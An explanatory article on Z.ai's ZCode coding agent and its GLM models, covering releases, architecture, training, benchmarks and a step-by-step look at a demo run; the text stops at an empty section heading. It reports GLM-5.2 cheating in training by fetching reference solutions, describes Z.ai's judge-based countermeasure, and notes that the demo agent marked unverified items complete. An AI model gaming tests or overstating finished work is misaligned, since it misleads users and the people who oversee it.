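# ZCode, Z.ai's desktop coding agent built on GLM-5.2

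## What is ZCode, and how did it come to be launched in July 2026?

ZCode is a free desktop application for writing software with an AI agent. Its maker, Z.ai, is a Beijing company better known in China as Zhipu AI. The user opens a folder of code and describes in ordinary language what the program should do. The agent then plans the work, edits files, runs commands and checks the outcome. Z.ai calls ZCode an "Agentic Development Environment", which refers to a fairly simple change of layout. The conversation with the agent replaces the text editor at the center of older programming tools, and the file list, the terminal (a window for typed commands), the browser preview and the record of changes sit around it.

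Z.ai introduced ZCode internationally on July 1, 2026 in a post on X, reproduced in MCP Directory's *ZCode vs Claude Code*. The post called it "the official development environment for GLM-5.2", then the company's newest language model, and offered it for macOS, Windows and Linux. Subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan, Z.ai's monthly subscription for using its models in programming tools, would get 1.5 times their usual usage quota when working in ZCode. The bonus ran until July 31, according to Techzine's *Z.ai takes on Cursor and Claude Code with free ZCode*. People who already paid another model provider could connect that account instead ("bring your own key"), and new users got a free trial. Z.ai's download page, *Simple, Fast, Vibe‑Ready*, labeled the Linux version "beta".

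The ZCode application is free, but the model behind it normally runs on a provider's servers, where every request costs money. Z.ai earns its share of that money through the Coding Plan.

ZCode entered an already crowded market. OODA Loop's *Z.ai launches ZCode to challenge Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot* lists the three products in its title and Google's Antigravity as direct competitors. Claude Code comes from the American AI company Anthropic, Copilot from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and Cursor from a firm that SpaceX had recently bought. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* adds OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

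### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It can answer a question or write a function from a description. It reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and providers measure and charge for use by the token. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GLM-5.2 has a context window of one million tokens, enough to fit many software projects in full.

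A language model by itself only writes text and cannot open a file or test the code it produces. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. The software that makes this possible is called a harness, which *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* (Shen, 2026) defines as "a control system that helps large language models execute tasks autonomously". ZCode is a harness with a graphical interface, and like other harnesses it gives the model its context, carries out the actions it requests and limits what it may do.

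Z.ai's demonstration on *Simple, Fast, Vibe‑Ready* illustrates the loop. The user asks for a game of Gomoku (five in a row) against a computer opponent. The agent tries and fails to list the contents of the project folder. It runs a second command, reads the error message and concludes that there is no existing program to extend. It then writes three files, runs a syntax check on one of them, notices that the page would fetch a font from the internet and removes the font. At the end, it reports that the syntax check passed but that it never opened the game in a browser, so somebody still has to test it by playing. The agent produces 734 lines of code in about three minutes, and the progress panel shows 89,000 tokens.

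During such a run, the model writes a request to run a command, and the harness runs it and adds the output to the context window for the model to read, so the model never accesses the disk directly. The harness also enforces the user's restrictions, such as the "Ask before changes" setting shown below the conversation in the demonstration.

This is an advertisement. The command output is dated April 19, 2026, eight weeks before subscribers could use GLM-5.2, yet the label next to it reads "GLM-5.2". Z.ai's staff may have had an early copy of the model, or someone may have changed the label later. Either way, the example shows how an agent works but is poor evidence of how well ZCode performs.

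A model has open weights if anyone may download its parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines under a stated licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights under the permissive MIT licence, so other companies can also sell access to it. Anthropic's Claude models, by contrast, are available only as a service.

Git is the standard program for tracking changes to code. It stores every saved version of a project, and programmers call a project tracked this way a repository. The history includes deleted material, so anyone with a full copy of the repository can still find a password that a programmer saved by mistake and removed the next day.

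### Z.ai and its GLM models

Z.ai's founders built the company on research from the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. The city government also calls Z.ai the world's first listed company to focus on foundation models for artificial general intelligence, meaning large general-purpose models that might one day match people across most intellectual work. The city is praising a local firm, and whether the claim is true depends on how the category is defined.

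The company behind ZCode goes by three names. It uses the brand Z.ai abroad, Chinese newspapers call it Zhipu, and its shares trade in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, as Shen explains.

GLM is Z.ai's family of language models, and new versions come out often. When VibeCodeHQ, a directory of coding tools, checked the Coding Plan in March 2026, the more expensive tiers gave access to GLM-5 and the cheapest to GLM-4.7. GLM-5.2 followed in June, and by mid-November the current model was GLM-5.3. GLM-5.4 replaced it later that month. Reviews of ZCode from July and December therefore describe the application running on different models, even where the screenshots look alike.

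### From Z Code to ZCode 3.0

ZCode had been available for about six months when Z.ai announced it worldwide. Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Lightweight AI Code Editor Z Code* (2025) reported the first release, then spelled "Z Code", on December 26, 2025. That version was a lightweight editor in which programmers could use Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini as agents. Users could go back to an earlier step of a conversation, change it and run it again. The editor also asked for approval before an agent changed a file or ran a command.

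These agents normally run in the terminal, where users work with them through typed commands and plain text. AI Insight Log's *Z Code Unites Claude, Gemini, and Codex* describes the early Z Code, then an alpha version for macOS and Windows, as a graphical layer over such command-line tools. Z.ai supplied the interface, while the agents themselves came from other companies. All three agents shared a single dialog box, and Z.ai promised that users could switch between them with one key.

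Z.ai developed the application quickly. Nero, a software catalogue, lists sixteen versions between 0.9.1 and 0.25.0. Much of what reporters described in July as a new product was in place by the spring of 2026. Bitdoze's *Z Code Review* found that the application by then had its own file manager, terminal, Git panel and browser preview. It saved a checkpoint with each message so that users could undo the agent's work, and it let them steer a desktop session from a phone. It could also use models from several companies, including Z.ai's GLM-5.

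Version 3.0, released on June 13, 2026, made ZCode a different kind of product. DoNews' *智谱发布ZCode 3.0* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that Z.ai switched the application entirely to its own ZCode Agent, which it adapted closely to GLM-5.2. The release also added a workspace that groups tasks, a knowledge base about the user's project and a visual map of Git branches. The news item adds that later versions would focus on Z.ai's own agent and that the company would stop maintaining support for third-party agents.

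In December, a ZCode user who picked Claude Code got Anthropic's harness, including its way of gathering context, calling tools and asking permission. From version 3.0, a user can still connect an Anthropic account and choose a Claude model, but Z.ai's harness runs it. ZCode still supports "bring your own key", but if DoNews is right, it no longer lets users bring their own agent.

The DoNews report should be read with care because it carries a notice that a language model generated the text, but other evidence supports most of it. On July 1 a banner on *Simple, Fast, Vibe‑Ready* advertised "ZCode 3.0" as optimised for GLM-5.2. In a comment on Product Hunt's *ZCode* page, a user who had worked with the application since its first version "late last year" called the 3.0 upgrade a massive leap. *ZCode AI Review 2026* (Dragos, 2026), a hands-on review from November, lists the ZCode Agent as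 the default, along with many outside models that a user can connect, but doesn't mention Claude Code or Codex as agents to run inside ZCode. DoNews is the only source for the claim that Z.ai stopped maintaining the third-party agents, and for when it did so. The download page slightly complicates this claim, since in July it still advertised combining "the best AI agents" with the user's existing tools. That sentence fits the December product better than the July one, and it may simply be old copy.

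Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the new agent together. On June 13, TMTPost reported in *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* that Z.ai would open the model to every tier of the Coding Plan that evening and release the weights the following week. So for a short time, the Coding Plan and ZCode were the main ways to try the model.

### Why July

ZCode already existed when Z.ai launched it internationally on July 1. The download page offered version 3.2.2 that day, and according to MCP Directory, Z.ai had moved on to the 3.3 series within about a week. The launch's additions were mostly commercial: an English-language campaign, the quota bonus and the trial. Linux support was also recent, since the spring version ran only on macOS and Windows.

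ZCode launched at a good time for Z.ai. GLM-5.2 had won admirers in Silicon Valley, where some people compared its release to the stir the Chinese firm DeepSeek caused in 2025. Shen observes that harnesses had become a major area of competition between Chinese and American laboratories. Anthropic, meanwhile, was having trouble with developers abroad. It was removing hidden code that tracked Chinese users of Claude Code, and in June the United States had temporarily blocked people outside the country from using Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine calls Z.ai's timing strategic because of that block, though Washington had lifted it by the time ZCode launched.

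This seems right about the marketing but doubtful as an explanation of why Z.ai built the product. Z.ai had been working on the application since at least December and released its own agent at about the time the block began, so it is very unlikely to have built the agent in response. The trouble at Anthropic gave foreign programmers a reason to look at an alternative that Z.ai had ready. Zixuan Li, the company's head of global operations, took a friendlier tone, writing on X that Z.ai had built ZCode by "standing on the shoulders of an incredible open developer community". The credit was fair, since the first version ran entirely on other companies' agents.

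### Releases since the launch

Z.ai updates ZCode so often that descriptions of it quickly go out of date. Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the company's notes, lists at least fifteen releases between September 17 and December 1. The first digit of the version number is a poor guide to how much changed. Version 4.0.0 came out one day after 3.19.1 with a much shorter list of new features, and its main addition was a new model.

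- August 11, 2026: Z.ai formally released Goal Mode (which keeps the agent working until it has met a stated goal), subagents (helper agents for parts of a task), remote control and idle-time tasks. Yicai's *智谱宣布ZCode全面升级，四大新功能上线* (2026) also reports that the company refilled every subscriber's quota to celebrate a million users. Goals and control by phone had already featured in the July launch.
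- September 2026: ZCode turned out to be packaging users' local repositories and attempting to upload them to the cloud, as Li (2026), in *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap*, reports. Version 3.14.0, on September 19, included a fix for "abnormal uploads in the repository wiki".
- September 21, 2026: TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) reported that Z.ai had apologised and published ZCode's code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software.
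- November 23, 2026: Version 4.0.0 brought GLM-5.4, which can interpret images and which Z.ai describes as stronger at general coding.
- December 1, 2026: Version 4.1.2 let the agent control the user's own Chrome or Edge browser and added five interface languages, Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese among them.

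## What does the GLM-5.2 model contribute?

How well ZCode understands a project, plans a change and writes the code depends mainly on its language model, which was GLM-5.2 at the July launch. Most of the changes in ZCode's release notes concern the harness instead.

### Size, memory and cost

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them to process any one token, according to Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. This design is called a mixture of experts. A conventional language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. In a mixture of experts, much of each layer is divided into separate blocks (the "experts"), and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them.

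The design greatly reduces computation. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so GLM-5.2 needs about 80 billion operations per token, while a conventional model of the same size would need about 1.5 trillion. A server still has to keep all 744 billion parameters in memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. That takes about 1.5 terabytes at the 16-bit precision of Z.ai's main version and half as much in the 8-bit version. GLM-5.2 is economical for a company that serves many customers at once, but an ordinary laptop can't run it.

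GLM-5.2's context window of one million tokens is five times as long as GLM-5's window of 200,000. To produce a new token, a model uses earlier ones in a step called attention. Standard attention compares each token with every token before it, so processing the longer window would take about 25 times as many comparisons.

GLM-5 already used DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that needs less computation than full attention. A lightweight component called the indexer first picks out the earlier tokens that look relevant, and the model attends only to those. But the indexer still has to scan the whole text, and in GLM-5 it did so in every layer. GLM-5.2 runs the indexer once every four layers and reuses its selection in the other three. Z.ai calls this IndexShare and reports that it cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at the full context length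 of a million tokens. A coding agent needs a long context window because files, command output and the record of its own actions all have to fit in it.

The model can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, gives its speed as 103 tokens per second in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, so a response of that length would take about 20 minutes. The limit applies to each response, and an agent's task is made up of many responses. GLM-5.2 accepts only text, so an agent running on it can read a web page's code and error messages but can't look at a screenshot to see whether the buttons overlap.

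Users can set the effort level to High or Max, which controls how much the model reasons in writing before it answers. Max is the default, and developers who call the model directly can also turn reasoning off. Reasoning uses tokens, and the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), counted 43,000 output tokens per task for GLM-5.2, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. Some of GLM-5.2's improvement over GLM-5.1 probably comes from this extra writing.

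Under GLM-5.2's MIT licence, users have to do little more than keep the copyright notice. Z.ai also says in its model description, on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, that there are "no regional limits". The phrase is pointed because the American block on Anthropic's models came in the same month.

### How Z.ai trained the model

GLM-5.2 builds on GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026. In pre-training, the first stage of training, GLM-5 learned to predict the next token across 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. The second stage, post-training, relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

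Reinforcement learning is slow for agents because one attempt may finish in minutes while another runs for hours, and most chips sit idle if they all have to wait for the slowest attempt. Z.ai built an asynchronous system called slime that lets training continue while some attempts are still running. Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues (2026) credit their asynchronous methods with better planning and self-correction in *GLM-5*, the model's technical report. They also adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend. That work covered the software for running the model, so it doesn't show that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on Chinese hardware.

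Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.2, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes two changes to the training method. Earlier GLM models made several attempts at each task and earned a larger reward for attempts that beat the group's average. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that Z.ai had to cut attempts into pieces, which made the averages hard to compute. The company therefore switched to Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method in which a second model (the critic) evaluates each attempt separately.

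The other change dealt with cheating during training. A coding task usually ends with a pass-or-fail test, and an agent with internet access can sometimes pass by downloading the reference solution from GitHub. GLM-5.2 took such shortcuts more often than GLM-5.1. Z.ai added rules that flagged suspicious actions and had another language model judge each one. When the judge found a shortcut, the system blocked the action and returned dummy data so the attempt could continue.

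### Results at launch

Z.ai published scores alongside the model, and outside testers published theirs within days. In the table below, the SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE comparisons come from Z.ai, except for the Terminal-Bench figure credited to Artificial Analysis. The WebDev scores come from Arena.ai, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Rivals | Who produced GLM-5.2's score |
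|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing problems and adding features in real repositories | 62.1 | Claude Opus 4.8: 69.2; GPT-5.5: 58.6 | Z.ai |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Completing tasks through typed commands | 81.0 | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.0 | Z.ai |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The same | 78 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSWE | Longer software engineering tasks | 46.2 | Claude Opus 4.8: 58; GPT-5.5: 70 | Z.ai |
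| Code Arena WebDev | Human votes on web development work | 1,593 | Claude Fable 5: 1,654 | Arena.ai's voters |
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | Nine tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work | 51 | Claude Opus 4.8: 56; GPT-5.5: 55 | Artificial Analysis |

Z.ai's reported scores are fairly close to independent results on the same tests. Artificial Analysis measured 78 on Terminal-Bench, where Z.ai reported 81.0, and 89 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Z.ai reported 91.2. Z.ai's SWE-bench Pro score warrants a little more caution because Z.ai ran that test itself with a "tailored instruction prompt", according to the footnotes reproduced on FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2*. A prompt written to suit one model can raise its score.

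GLM-5.2 ranked second overall on the WebDev board, 61 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo formula, that gap means voters would prefer Claude Fable 5 about 59 times in 100. This is a respectable result for a model anyone can download, although voters may be judging how a web page looks more than the quality of its code.

GLM-5.2 came close to its American rivals on contained tasks but fell well behind when it had to keep a large project coherent from start to finish. On NL2Repo, which tests whether a model can build a whole repository from a written description, it scored 48.9 to Claude Opus 4.8's 69.7. The Decoder noted that it scored half as much as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long tasks such as building a compiler. Both results matter for ZCode because Z.ai advertises it for building complete programs from a description.

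### GLM-5.3 and training in task environments

Z.ai improved on these scores two months later with GLM-5.3, announced on August 14. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, because the base model had not changed. Its score on DeepSWE rose from 46.2 to 66.9. On Terminal Bench 3.0, a harder successor to the version in the table, its score rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and no model in Z.ai's comparison scored above 34.6. In each attempt on that test, the agent works for up to ten hours in an isolated copy of the task's computer system, and a separate program scores the files the agent leaves behind.

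The score on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 81.0 for GLM-5.2 to 88.2 for GLM-5.3, but this comparison is less reliable. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code and GLM-5.2 in a different harness, so some of the rise may come from the change of harness.

Z.ai got these gains mostly by giving the model more and better practice in environments, which are simulated workspaces with files, tools and a task. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as wanting tasks that "look less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work". In one example from DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model received a machine learning engineer's working setup, found out why a training pipeline had slowed down and fixed it. It then had to prove that the faster version produced equally good output.

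Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had agents build them too. A faulty scoring program would reward the model for the wrong behavior thousands of times, so for each environment Z.ai built a verifier, a grader agent that first checked whether the task was solvable and then scored the model's work. The builders hid the reference solution from the grader. Its verdicts counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected both an unfinished one and an untouched workspace. These checks would catch a grader that approves everything. They are less likely to catch one that accepts a clever but wrong answer, which may be why Z.ai also studied the model's attempts to game its rewards.

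Outside evidence supports the improvement. KrASIA reported in August that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, Proximal's benchmark of difficult software projects. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the model 60 points on its index, 7 more than GLM-5.2 scored on the same version of the index. Some of Z.ai's own figures are harder to check. For the SWE-Marathon and PostTrainBench benchmarks, Z.ai removed some of the original anti-cheating checks, which it said had rejected valid work, and used a language model to inspect the solutions instead.

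Z.ai had also included tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and the model was better at exploiting flaws than the company had expected. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on software, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai decided to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing and strengthening. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in response that open models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing closed model, but his worry is reasonable, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

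Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 by late October, according to Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 came with an MIT licence, but Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 without announcing one, so a company that wants to build on the newer model would need to check whether the same terms apply.

### GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August. It had first appeared as Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, and became popular there before Z.ai confirmed it had made the model. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence. According to the hosting company Vultr, the model has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and has layers with 288 experts, of which each token uses eight.

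Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* gives the small model 57 points, only three fewer than GLM-5.3, at about an eighth of the cost per task. Vultr says the model handles images as well as text and has a context window of up to a million tokens, while Artificial Analysis lists text only and 400,000 tokens. DeepLearning.AI also calls it multimodal, so the Artificial Analysis entry may describe an early or limited version of the service.

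### GLM-5.4 and the current leaders

GLM-5.4 became available to Coding Plan subscribers on November 23 with image input and a million-token context window, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Image input removes a practical limitation of GLM-5.2 in ZCode, because GLM-5.4 can inspect a picture of the page it has built.

GLM-5.4 also has a new architecture, and is Z.ai's first flagship "Loop Transformer". In an ordinary transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer processes a token once. GLM-5.4 passes each token through a block of 28 layers twice, and the second pass refines the results of the first. This adds computation per token without adding parameters. Z.ai argues that jobs such as large software projects need more computation per token rather than more stored knowledge, according to *GLM-5.4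 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026).

Z.ai retrained its February GLM-5 base model to loop, according to 송 (2026) in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, a Korean article that draws on The Decoder. It chose this approach because models trained with loops from the start had done worse than ordinary ones given the same amount of computation. In early trials, the second pass made the numbers inside the network grow until later layers received values that had not occurred in training, so Z.ai added gates that control how much of each pass's output goes forward. The two passes also share most of their working memory, and the second reuses the first's selection of relevant tokens, which keeps the memory and computation needed for long contexts manageable.

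Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion parameters, performs like a model with two to three trillion. It published no benchmark scores for the model itself at release. The figures in its announcement come from a trial with a 30-billion-parameter model, in which looping raised the score from 19.2 to 30.4 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 47.6 to 56.3 on GPQA Diamond. Looping also made the model's answers on GPQA Diamond 11.7 percent shorter, which Z.ai says is because some of the reasoning moved from written text into the extra pass.

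This is decent evidence that looping helps a small model, though the looped version received about 10 percent more training computation than the version it was compared with. It is much weaker evidence about GLM-5.2, which had already scored 99.2 on the 2026 edition of the same competition. A large model therefore has almost no room for that kind of gain, and the trial doesn't show how much looping helps with difficult coding work.

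Early outside impressions are mixed and rest on subjective judgments of a few creative tasks. The programmer Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, asked that model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, a favorite informal test, and found the result similar in quality to GLM-5.3's. Reviewers at the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), in *实测GLM-5.4*, preferred GLM-5.4 to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for a night-time cityscape, a game's control layout and video effects.

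At first, only users of the Coding Plan and some partner applications could try GLM-5.4. On December 2, Z.ai opened it to developers who pay by the token, at its predecessor's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The company said at release that it would publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening", but didn't name a date or a licence. In the meantime, anyone can run GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3-Flash on their own servers under the MIT licence.

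The best independent guide to where Z.ai stands is still a test of GLM-5.3. In the summer, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version, on which GLM-5.3 scored 32 and the new leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. GLM-5.3 tied for first among models with released weights but ranked below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

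Anthropic had released a stronger model, and the new tests separate models that had scored similarly on the old ones. GLM-5.3 itself had not become worse. The best open-weight contender, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still unreleased, trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the index and by 12 on the new one. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test in the new index that measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change, Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent and no open-weight model scored above 28. GLM-5.4 would need a very large improvement over GLM-5.3 to close that gap, and Z.ai has so far published no evidence of one.

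## How does the ZCode Agent carry out a coding task?

The ZCode Agent works in the same loop of actions and results whichever GLM model it runs on. An ordinary task ends when the model answers the user instead of requesting another action. Goal Mode adds a separate test for completion. For example, Z.ai's launch page, *Simple, Fast, Vibe‑Ready*, shows the agent's run for a Gomoku game from the request to the final report, including failed commands.

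### The Gomoku game, step by step

The user's request sets two conditions. The computer has to make strategic moves, and the program has to detect a win accurately.

The agent first tries to list the files in the project folder, but the attempt fails. It then runs `git status --short`, which lists files with uncommitted changes in a Git repository. This fails too, because the folder isn't a Git repository. The agent concludes from these two errors that there is no existing program and that it should start from scratch. That conclusion seems to have been right, but the evidence for it was weak, because many folders contain code without a Git repository and neither command had shown the agent what was in this one. If the folder had already contained an `index.html`, the same reasoning could have led the agent to overwrite it.

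Next, the agent writes three files. `index.html` (62 lines) holds the page's structure, `styles.css` (200 lines) its appearance, and `app.js` (471 lines) the rules and the computer opponent. The opponent gives each nearby candidate move points for extending its own lines, blocking the player's lines and staying near the center, then plays the move with the highest score. The agent's description includes no search beyond that move, so a player who sets up two threats at once may well beat it. The agent also adds an overlay, which the user hadn't asked for, showing the moves the computer rated highest.

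The agent then checks its work with `node --check app.js`. Node runs JavaScript outside a browser, but with this option it only checks whether the file is valid JavaScript. The check would catch a missing bracket but not a mistake in the game's rules, such as declaring a winner after four stones. The other two files get no automatic check. Removing the web font so that the game works offline deletes seven lines and adds one, which brings the total shown on the page to 734 lines added and 7 removed, leaving 727 lines in the finished game.

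The most reassuring part of the demonstration is that the agent admits it never opened the game in a browser, so the user knows what still needs testing. But the agent tested neither of the user's two conditions, and it could have tested one without a browser by writing a short Node script to place five stones in a row in each direction and check whether the program detected them. The progress panel still marks all five items complete, including the mobile layout, which the agent had never viewed.

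The page probably isn't an unedited recording either. The Git panel shows a branch called `feat/gomoku-ai` and a button for saving changes to it, but Git had just reported that the folder wasn't a repository, and the run shows no command that creates one. The times also differ, with two minutes in the progress panel and three in the conversation. Z.ai's designers may have put a real conversation into a cleaned-up picture of the interface.

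### Working in an existing project

When the agent starts with an apparently empty folder, it doesn't have to understand code that somebody else has written, which is a large part of ordinary programming. In *A deep dive into ZCode*, Copes (2026) tested it more realistically, on the repository of a website with more than 1,700 posts, and asked it to find the latest post and suggest up to four improvements. The agent, running GLM-5.3 at low reasoning effort, began reading the repository and paused for permission before it ran a shell command. It then found the post, compared it with the rest of the site, and suggested improvements that dealt with dead-end links, a long section without a table of contents and an inconsistent time zone. Copes found this useful, but the task required only reading and advice, so it provides little evidence of how safely the agent edits a large project.

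Users can save the agent some searching by telling it where to look. According to Dragos, they can type @ to refer to a file, type # to bring in an earlier conversation, or use a button to attach screenshots or documents. Standing instructions, such as naming rules or notes on the program's structure, go in a text file called `AGENTS.md`, which ZCode loads into every conversation. Users can have one such file for all their projects and another for a single project. For users switching from Claude Code, ZCode copies the equivalent file, `CLAUDE.md`, during setup. After that it reads only its own version, so a team that uses both tools has to keep the two files consistent.

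ZCode can also write a guide to a project's architecture through Repo Wiki, the feature Z.ai later blamed for September's uploads. Each claim in the guide links to the code behind it, so the user can check the agent's understanding before approving a big change. In Plan mode, the agent presents a plan and waits for approval before editing anything. Copes recommends this for large changes because a wrong assumption is much quicker to find in a plan, which takes a minute to read, than in a long list of edits.

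### Reviewing and undoing changes

After the agent finishes, the user can view its edits to all the files side by side with the old text. ZCode saves checkpoints, so the user can undo the latest round of edits or return to the state after any earlier message. Since version 4.1.2, released on December 1, users who edit and resend an old message can choose whether to keep or revert the file changes that followed it.

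ZCode manages its own checkpoints and relies on Git for the permanent history. The Git panel marks modified files and lets the user describe and commit changes (save them as a new version in the repository), switch branches and look through past commits. Checkpoints are handy for experiments, but they only cover files. If the agent has run a command that changed an outside database, going back to an earlier message won't undo that change.

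### Context and caching

The progress panel in the Gomoku demonstration shows 89,000 tokens, although 727 lines of code probably come to fewer than 10,000. Most of the difference is likely to be repeated input. A language model has no memory between requests, so the agent has to resend the whole conversation at each step, including the instructions, tool descriptions, files it has read and command output.

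The harness keeps this record with the task. According to the blog Tech Growth, ZCode keeps the goal, files, terminal results, browser context, execution mode and Git state together in one task, so a user can ask the agent to fix "that error" without copying it from the terminal. Judging by the release notes that Releasebot collects, keeping all of this in order is difficult. On November 3, Z.ai fixed a fault that could leak content from one session into another. On November 22, it fixed the loss of subagents and activity records after a restart, and a day later it fixed the occasional loss of context when a user switched models.

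A long enough task can fill even a million-token context window. Harnesses usually handle this through compaction, replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. Claude Code lets users set the length at which this happens, and Copes's configuration for running GLM-5.3 there raises it to a million tokens. Compacting later preserves more detail but makes the requests before it longer. Before Z.ai fixed the problem on October 20, ZCode conversations that reached the context limit could stop responding. Since summaries can drop details, instructions that must survive a long session are safer in `AGENTS.md` than in an early message.

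ZCode also saves room by leaving text out until the model needs it. Since December 1, the model has read individual pages on demand when a PDF has more than ten pages.

Caching makes the repetition cheaper. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a request and reuses them if the next request starts with exactly the same text. This suits agents because each request mostly repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. Dragos gives the price of GLM-5.3 as $1.40 per million input tokens, or $0.26 if they are cached.

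Z.ai claims that 98 percent of ZCode's context comes from the cache, according to an unsigned news digest, *Zhipu AI Upgrades ZCode Coding Harness with Agentic Features and Quota Resets*. At that rate, a million input tokens would cost about $0.28 on average, 80 percent less than without caching. The digest is a weak source, but the figure is plausible for long sessions, and the weekly usage estimates in Dragos's review are based on a similar rate of 95 percent. The rate would be lower for short tasks and for sessions in which the early text keeps changing. Compaction also lowers it, because a new summary changes the text near the start and the provider has to process what follows again.

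The savings matter most for long tasks. MCP Directory reports that one user's GLM-5.2 task consumed about 55 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many as the Gomoku game used. Caching doesn't free space in the context window, because a cached token takes up as much room as any other.

### Tools on demand

Harnesses usually put a description of each tool, including how to call it, into the context so that the model can use it. These descriptions take up more space as a user connects more outside services. On October 20, Z.ai added tool search, which lets the agent find and load a tool when a task needs it. The context for renaming a variable no longer has to include instructions for editing spreadsheets, but the agent might miss a useful tool if it searches for the wrong thing.

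The harness also has to handle the model's mistakes. Since November 3, ZCode has stopped runs that keep repeating an action without making progress. Version 3.19.1, released on November 22, suggests similar names when the model misspells a tool name and intercepts commands that would hold up the whole task for too long. These fixes keep small errors from wasting long stretches of work. Programmers can check how Z.ai has done this because the code it published in September includes the desktop, browser and terminal-agent components, according to TechNode.

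### Subagents

A search through hundreds of files can fill the context window with text the agent will never need again. A subagent keeps that text out of the main conversation by working in its own context window and returning only a summary, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains for Claude Code. But the main agent can't see anything the summary leaves out.

Accounts of when ZCode gained subagents seem to conflict. MCP Directory reported in July that GLM, Claude and DeepSeek subagents could work on the same task. Z.ai formally launched the feature on August 11, according to Yicai. But Copes wrote on September 1 that ZCode didn't support custom subagents and counted this among its main shortcomings.

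These accounts are consistent if "custom" has its usual meaning, which is that the user writes a subagent's instructions in advance for a recurring job, such as checking every change for security problems. The agent can start general-purpose subagents without that feature. Z.ai didn't announce custom subagents as a new feature in its release notes from September 17 to December 1, but by November Dragos had listed plugins that add specialized agents, and the December 1 notes mention "built-in sub-agents", which suggests that there are others. So ZCode had subagents by July, Z.ai formally released them in August, and specialized ones were available through plugins by November at the latest.

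Since November 22, subagents have worked in the background by default, which leaves the main conversation free. Since December 1, a background subagent can also reply and then carry on with its own task. The same release made the small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the default for built-in subagents when the main agent runs on GLM-5.4 and the user hasn't picked another model. Per token, Flash uses about a third as much of a subscriber's quota as GLM-5.3. It suits tasks like finding files or reading logs, but the user may prefer a stronger model for a difficult bug.

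### Scripted workflows

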